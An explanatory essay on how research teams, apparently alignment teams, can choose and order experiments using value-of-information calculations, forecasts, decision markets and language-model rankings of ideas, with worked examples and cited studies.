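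| Chance that the technique works | Best choice without a test | Expected value of that choice | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Adopt | 84 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | Adopt | 36 | 24 | 7.2 |
| 50% | Adopt | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| 37.5% | Either | 0 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 20% | Reject | 0 | 20 | 6.4 |

Now suppose that a perfect test reduces the payoff by 10 units. The project leader gives the technique a 90 percent chance of working, when 60 percent would be right. The leader therefore calculates the test's value as only 6, skips it and adopts the technique. The expected result is 36, whereas testing first would have given 60 − 10, or 50.

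Many forecasting errors don't cause this harm. A perfect test that costs 10 is worth running whenever the chance of success is between 10 and about 83 percent, so a leader who said 80 percent would still have been right to run it. Teams skip valuable tests mostly when someone gives an extreme probability without good reason. If the leader's earlier forecasts of 90 percent came true only 60 percent of the time, the team should use 60 percent in the calculation.

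*A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program for patients* describes the value of perfect information as the most that a decision maker would pay for it. Real experiments are worth less because their results can be wrong. If the team starts out 90 percent confident that the technique works, a bad result from a test that is right 80 percent of the time lowers that confidence only to 69 percent. The team would adopt the technique whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing. If the team starts at 60 percent, the same test is worth 7.2, which is still too little to justify running it if it also costs 10. In that case the overconfident leader would have been right to skip the test, even though the leader's reason for skipping it was wrong.

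### Why not test whatever is most uncertain?

A simpler rule is to run the experiment whose result the team is least sure of. This rule is close to optimal in the example, where a perfect test is worth 30 at a probability of 50 percent and at most 37.5 at any other. But the rule doesn't account for stakes, which the example holds fixed.

If a failure would lose 1,000 units instead of 60, and the team is 95 percent sure the technique works, adopting it without a test has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45. A perfect test would be worth 50, more than any test in the table, even though the team is almost certain of the answer. By contrast, if a team is evenly split on which of two datasets makes a model more sycophantic but has no plan that depends on the answer, an experiment would settle the argument without improving any decision.

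Looking for surprising results has a similar problem. A result with a 2 percent chance would be very surprising, but it will probably not occur. Measured by the logarithmic score, the expected surprise from such an experiment is 0.10, compared with 0.69 when both outcomes are equally likely. A team that maximizes expected surprise on yes-or-no questions will therefore choose the most uncertain ones. An unlikely result is worth looking for if the team could gain enough by acting on it. For example, a 2 percent chance of a discovery that would save 1,000 units is worth 20 units.

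### Ordering the steps of a project

Forecasts can also help a team decide what to do first within a project. For projects in which every step has to succeed, one machine learning researcher recommends starting with the steps that are likely to fail and quick to try. People tend to start with the easy steps, and then throw that work away when a hard step fails.

If a failure shows only at the end of a step, the team can divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes and start with the step that has the highest result. In the following invented example, a team wants to build a monitor that detects deception from a model's activations, and it can do the project's three steps in any order.

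| Step | Time | Chance of success | Chance of failure per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an interface for human raters | 10 days | 95% | 0.5% |
| Get permission to use the model's activations | 1 day | 80% | 20% |
| Show that a simple classifier detects deception in existing data | 4 days | 40% | 15% |

In the order listed, the team would spend an average of 10 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 4, or about 14 days, before it finished or gave up. If it seeks the permission first, then tries the classifier and builds the interface last, the average is 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 10, or 7.4 days. The project has a 30 percent chance of success in either order, but a failed attempt takes much less time on average in the second.

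A second version of the method assumes that a failure can become apparent at any moment during a step. The team then ranks steps by

failure rate = −ln(chance of success) / time.

This gives 0.22 per day for the permission, 0.23 for the classifier and 0.005 for the interface. The order of the first two hardly matters, but the interface should still come last. This ranking is also fairly robust to overconfidence. If the project leader gave the classifier a 90 percent chance, its failure rate would still be about five times that of the interface.

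The researcher also advises looking for a quick way to learn whether each step is feasible before doing any of them properly. The team could try the classifier on fifty transcripts in an afternoon. If it fails, the team should ask why, because one failed classifier rules out only a tiny share of the possible ones. The researcher reports finishing a project every four months with this approach, after more than a year of little progress, but other changes contributed, and one person's experience is weak evidence anyway. The arithmetic is still sound as long as the estimates are roughly right.

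### A market that chose experiments

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used forecasts to choose which studies to replicate. A decision market is a prediction market whose organizers use its prices to decide what to do. The team gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 online experiments, all from one journal. Traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17.

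Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83 percent), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest prices (33 percent). The average prices in the two groups were 87 and 30 percent, close to the actual replication rates. A gap this large between the replication rates would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Holzmeister and colleagues had set a stricter threshold in advance and call the evidence suggestive.

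As in the earlier replication projects, a survey of the same people did nearly as well as the market. The survey's average forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes and a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.51 and 0.19 for the market prices. A team that wants to rank possible experiments could probably survey its colleagues instead of running a market.

Replicating studies from both ends of the ranking was a good way to test the forecasts. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest other rules for practical use. Someone who wants to correct false findings could replicate the studies with the lowest prices, and someone who wants to learn as much as possible could choose those near 50 percent. Choosing the most uncertain studies makes sense if a mistake about any of the studies would be about equally harmful.

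The two random studies were included to give traders a reason to forecast honestly. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show why traders might otherwise mislead, using the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80, so the expert can make money only by correcting the forecast for A. But the manager can score that forecast only after hiring A. The expert therefore gains by raising the forecast for A to 70 percent and pushing the forecast for B below that, which leads the manager to hire A, the worse developer.

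Chen and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can fully remove this temptation to misreport unless every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The organizers also have to pay more for forecasts about unlikely choices. In the replication project, each of the 17 studies in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn, so the payoffs on the ones drawn were 8.5 times as large. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must therefore sometimes choose an option that looks worse. Making the chances of choosing such options very small leads to erratic rewards and large possible losses.

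Few alignment teams will run a market, but researchers can be tempted to skew their forecasts even without one. A researcher whose favored project competes with a colleague's can give the colleague's a pessimistic forecast, and if the team never runs that project, nobody will find out whether the pessimism was justified. A team can score some of these forecasts by running a few rejected experiments chosen at random.

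### Language models that choose experiments

The replication project did not compare its way of choosing studies with any other. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) compared selection by forecast with random selection. They gave an AI agent 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible changes to its solution but could run only one. The team tried several ways of choosing which change to run.

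| How the agent chose | Average final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model compared the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| The language model also ran short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| The agent ran every candidate and kept the best (extra time not counted) | 0.748 |

A score of 1 matches the best published result. The language model achieved 42 percent of the improvement possible from running every candidate by reading alone, and 70 percent with pilots. Both versions needed only about 15 hours to match what random choice achieved in 24. Each version had a 59 percent chance of beating random choice on a randomly chosen task, but the improvement was only just statistically significant, with both 95 percent intervals starting barely above 50 percent.

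Short pilots improved forecasts much more per minute than long ones did. In a separate test on pairs of earlier solutions, three leading models picked the more promising one 65 to 67 percent of the time from reading alone. Accuracy was 79 percent with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84 percent with four hours. Foster and colleagues asked the models only to compare candidates because they had found forecasts of exact scores unreliable.

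Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied whether records of past experiments help a language model choose which experiments to run. They use "research world model" to mean a language model that predicts how a proposed change would affect a result. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, covering experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They simulated five research campaigns of eight rounds each. In each round, the model received sixteen new ideas and chose three to run. The best improvement it found was 15.8 percent larger with 244 records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6 percent larger with records from four other settings.

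Those percentages do not measure the benefit of forecasting, since the model also made forecasts when it had no records. Another of their tests compared the model with random choice. It measured how much improvement was lost when the three ideas chosen out of 16 did not include the best one. Across five settings, the average loss was 0.0111 bits per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text) for random choice, 0.0025 for the model without records and 0.0012 with records from other settings. The model's general knowledge therefore removed 77 percent of the loss, and the records removed about half of what remained. Chance may explain some of the remaining loss, because repeated runs of the unmodified systems typically differed by 0.003 to 0.006.

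The budget of 24 experiments also excludes the 244 experiments that produced the records. A team that already has such records can use them at little extra cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that forecasts for 16 ideas cost about 5 percent as much as running one typical experiment. In the setting where they compared the effect of records with the choice of model, the weakest of 13 language models ranked ideas better with records than the strongest did without them. Alignment teams therefore have a good reason to keep records of their failed experiments as well as their successful ones.

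Records of past experiments can mislead someone who applies them mechanically. For example, variants of an optimizer called Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that one variant would improve a system by 0.018. But this system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. The language model, without seeing any records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

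### How much a moderately good forecast gains

A forecaster who explains only half of the variation in results may not seem accurate enough to choose experiments. Bansal and colleagues give an approximation that suggests otherwise:

gain of the top-ranked idea / gain of the best idea ≈ √R².

If R² is 0.49, the idea that the forecaster ranks first will achieve about 70 percent of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. Even with an R² of 0.13, the figure is 36 percent.

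If forecasts and results follow normal distributions, the highest of ten forecasts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean forecast. The correlation between forecasts and results is √R², so the idea with the highest forecast has a result that is on average √R² × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean result. The best idea's result is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean result, so choosing by forecast achieves a fraction √R² of the gain from choosing the best idea.

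Suppose ten ideas reduce deception by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The best should reduce it by about 2 + 1.54 × 3, or 6.6 points. A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would pick an idea that reduces it by about 2 + 0.7 × 4.6, or 5.2 points on average, while a random pick would average 2.

The R² in the approximation should be the one for the ideas the team is choosing among, because the same model can forecast well on one task and badly on another. Half the ideas in the dataset of Bansal and colleagues were meant to make results worse, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. When every idea is a serious attempt to improve results, the results will probably be closer together and R² lower.

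If the average idea makes deception 4 points worse, an idea with 70 percent of the best idea's advantage over the average may still not reduce deception. Results in alignment also may not follow a normal distribution. If nine ideas do almost nothing and one works extremely well, the team's success depends on whether the forecaster recognizes that one idea, and we can't infer that from a correlation measured on more ordinary experiments. Because of the noise floor, even a perfect forecaster would fall short of the best measured result.

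### When value is hard to state

In the studies of language models, an experiment counted as better if it raised a score. Alignment researchers rarely have such a score. It is hard to put a number on the value of learning why a model deceives, and anyone who invents one can make a favored experiment look valuable.

Medicine has long faced the problem of choosing which studies to run. Minelli and Baio note that the choice depends on whose costs count. Lost working days may be the most important unknown to society but irrelevant to a health service. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, gave a committee that was selecting cancer trials an estimate of the value of each proposal. The committee scored nine proposals before and after seeing the estimates. It changed eight scores, but no recommendation switched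 between approval and rejection. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, started with the worst score and kept it. Some investigators complained that the method penalized them for testing expensive drugs. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 42 percent wanted to keep using the estimates, 41 percent were neutral and 17 percent were opposed.

Rough figures are often enough, and a team can check this by seeing whether different figures would change its choice. In the first example, suppose colleagues disagree about whether a failure would lose them 60 units or 600. At a 60 percent chance of success, a perfect test is worth 24 units if the loss is 60 and 60 units if it is 600. If the test uses 10 units, it is worth running either way, so they don't need to settle the disagreement.

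If a team can't agree on any numbers, it can still write down what it would do after each possible result. If every result would lead to the same next step, the experiment has no value for that decision. This check undervalues basic research, whose benefits may come through later work that nobody has planned. A team should judge such projects separately rather than invent a decision for them to inform.

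### Whether results carry over to later models

Researchers can agree on how an experiment will turn out and still disagree about whether to run it. In an online discussion, one machine learning researcher predicted that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, would find almost any experimental result less informative than the researcher did. The researcher gave the example of whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data, a question the researcher had guessed wrong on and whose answer the researcher found informative. Another participant replied that neither answer was clearly relevant to alignment. This participant argued that a sufficiently general AI will cope well with unfamiliar data by definition, and worried that its good behavior would carry over less well than its abilities.

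This kind of disagreement has a large effect on the value of a test. Suppose that the team with the safety technique plans to use it on a future model, but can run its perfect test only on a current one. There is some chance that the result carries over. Otherwise, it is unrelated to how the technique will perform, and the team can't tell which is the case. With a 60 percent chance that the technique works, the value of the test falls quickly:

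| Chance that the result carries over | Chance that the technique works after a bad result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 24 |
| 50% | 30% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 45% | 0 |

At 25 percent, even a bad result leaves the chance of success above 37.5 percent, so the team would adopt the technique anyway. Someone who accepts the 25 percent figure is therefore right to reject the test, while a more optimistic colleague considers it well worth its cost of 10. Better forecasts of the test result would not resolve their disagreement.

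Researchers could forecast whether results will carry over to new models. If a team repeats an experiment on each new model, it can count how often the earlier result still holds. Emergent misalignment already differs greatly between models, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that results carry over. The count isn't enough to establish whether they will carry over to an AI far more capable than any tested so far, but it is relevant to the many decisions that concern the next model.

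### The pull toward predictable work

Rewarding researchers for accurate forecasts may lead them to prefer experiments that are easy to forecast. Choosing experiments by their value of information discourages this, because a test whose result is already certain has no such value. A team can therefore score forecasts on accuracy but choose experiments by their value of information.

Ranking ideas by their expected results creates a less obvious bias, against risky ideas. Suppose one idea will certainly improve a safety measure by 3 points, while another has an even chance of improving it by 10 or worsening it by 5. The second idea has a lower expected result, 2.5 points. But a team that tests it can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't. The average gain is then 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, so the second idea is the better one to test.

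Wang and colleagues asked their model for the median result of each idea. An idea with a 40 percent chance of a large gain and a 60 percent chance of no gain has a median gain of zero, so this method could rank it below an idea that reliably produces a small gain. A team can avoid this problem by asking for the full distribution of results, or at least for the chance that the gain will be large enough to matter to the team.

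### Results on nobody's list

Researchers can't rank an experiment that nobody has proposed, or account for a result that nobody has imagined. Most teams would not have listed emergent misalignment as a possible result, for example. A team that ran only its highest-ranked experiments might never make such a discovery.

*Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs divide their resources, provides some evidence for keeping some resources for exploration (trying things in order to learn about them). It simulated what would have happened if the labs had worked only on what already looked best, and found that their output and citations would have fallen substantially. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and these labs may differ from alignment teams, but it fits the theory that exploration is valuable when information is incomplete.

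Estimates of the value of information can't settle exactly what share of experiments should be exploratory. If an ordinary experiment is worth 10 units, an open-ended one with a 2 percent chance of a discovery worth 1,000 is worth twice as much, but nobody knows the real values or odds. A team that runs about twenty substantial experiments a year might start by choosing fourteen for their estimated value, drawing two at random from the ideas it rejected, and leaving four for open-ended exploration without forecasts. This split is a judgment, and a team in a new area with few comparable results should probably explore more.

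Even two randomly chosen experiments a year can reveal a serious error in the forecasts. Suppose the team gives its rejected ideas a 10 percent chance of success and tests six of them over three years. If the forecasts are right, the chance that three or more succeed is about 1.6 percent. If half of such ideas work, the chance is about 66 percent. Three or more successes would therefore give the team good reason to distrust the forecasts it uses to reject ideas.

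Exploration can also take little effort. A few extra questions led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. A team can add a broad set of questions to every planned run and have somebody read a sample of the answers, with little extra effort compared with the training. When the team finds something strange, it can write a precise statement about it and collect forecasts before the follow-up experiment.
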